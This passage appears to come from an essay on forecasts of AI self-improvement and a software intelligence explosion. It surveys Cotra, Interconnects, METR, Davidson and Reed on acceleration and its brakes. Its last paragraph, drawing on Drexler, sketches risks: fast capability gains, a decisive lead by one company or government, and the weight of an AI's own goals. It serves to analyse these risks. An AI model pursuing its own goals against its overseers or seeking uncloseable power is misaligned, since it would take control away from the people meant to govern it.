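Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts progress closer to a straight line. In its account, models will still become central to AI development, but friction will build up, so that adding agents and computing also adds repetition and waste. In the calculation with generations of AI, this would mean that q soon returns to about 1. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

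Some algorithms help mainly at large scale, which could slow a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Some apparent algorithmic progress would therefore disappear if computing power stopped growing. Davidson expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time.

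Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence in every domain. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. An automated process can run a million tests of a coding model, but it would have to wait years to learn whether a new model runs drug programmes better. Much of METR's evidence likewise comes from tasks with clear answers. If Reed is right, Drexler's services won't soon cover every task, but a self-improving agent would have the same problem, because it too would need a way to tell whether a change had made it better at running a drug programme.

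None of these brakes is certain to work, and fast improvement is dangerous even without a general agent. Drexler says that research automation could bring criminal uses of AI, unpredictable failures, destabilising weapons and economic disruption sooner than people expect. A ten-fold advantage in research speed could also give one company or government a lead that nobody else could close, and the goals of its leaders would then matter as much as any goals the AI had. Companies keep the most informative evidence secret to avoid helping rivals, so outsiders might not learn about such a lead until it was already decisive.
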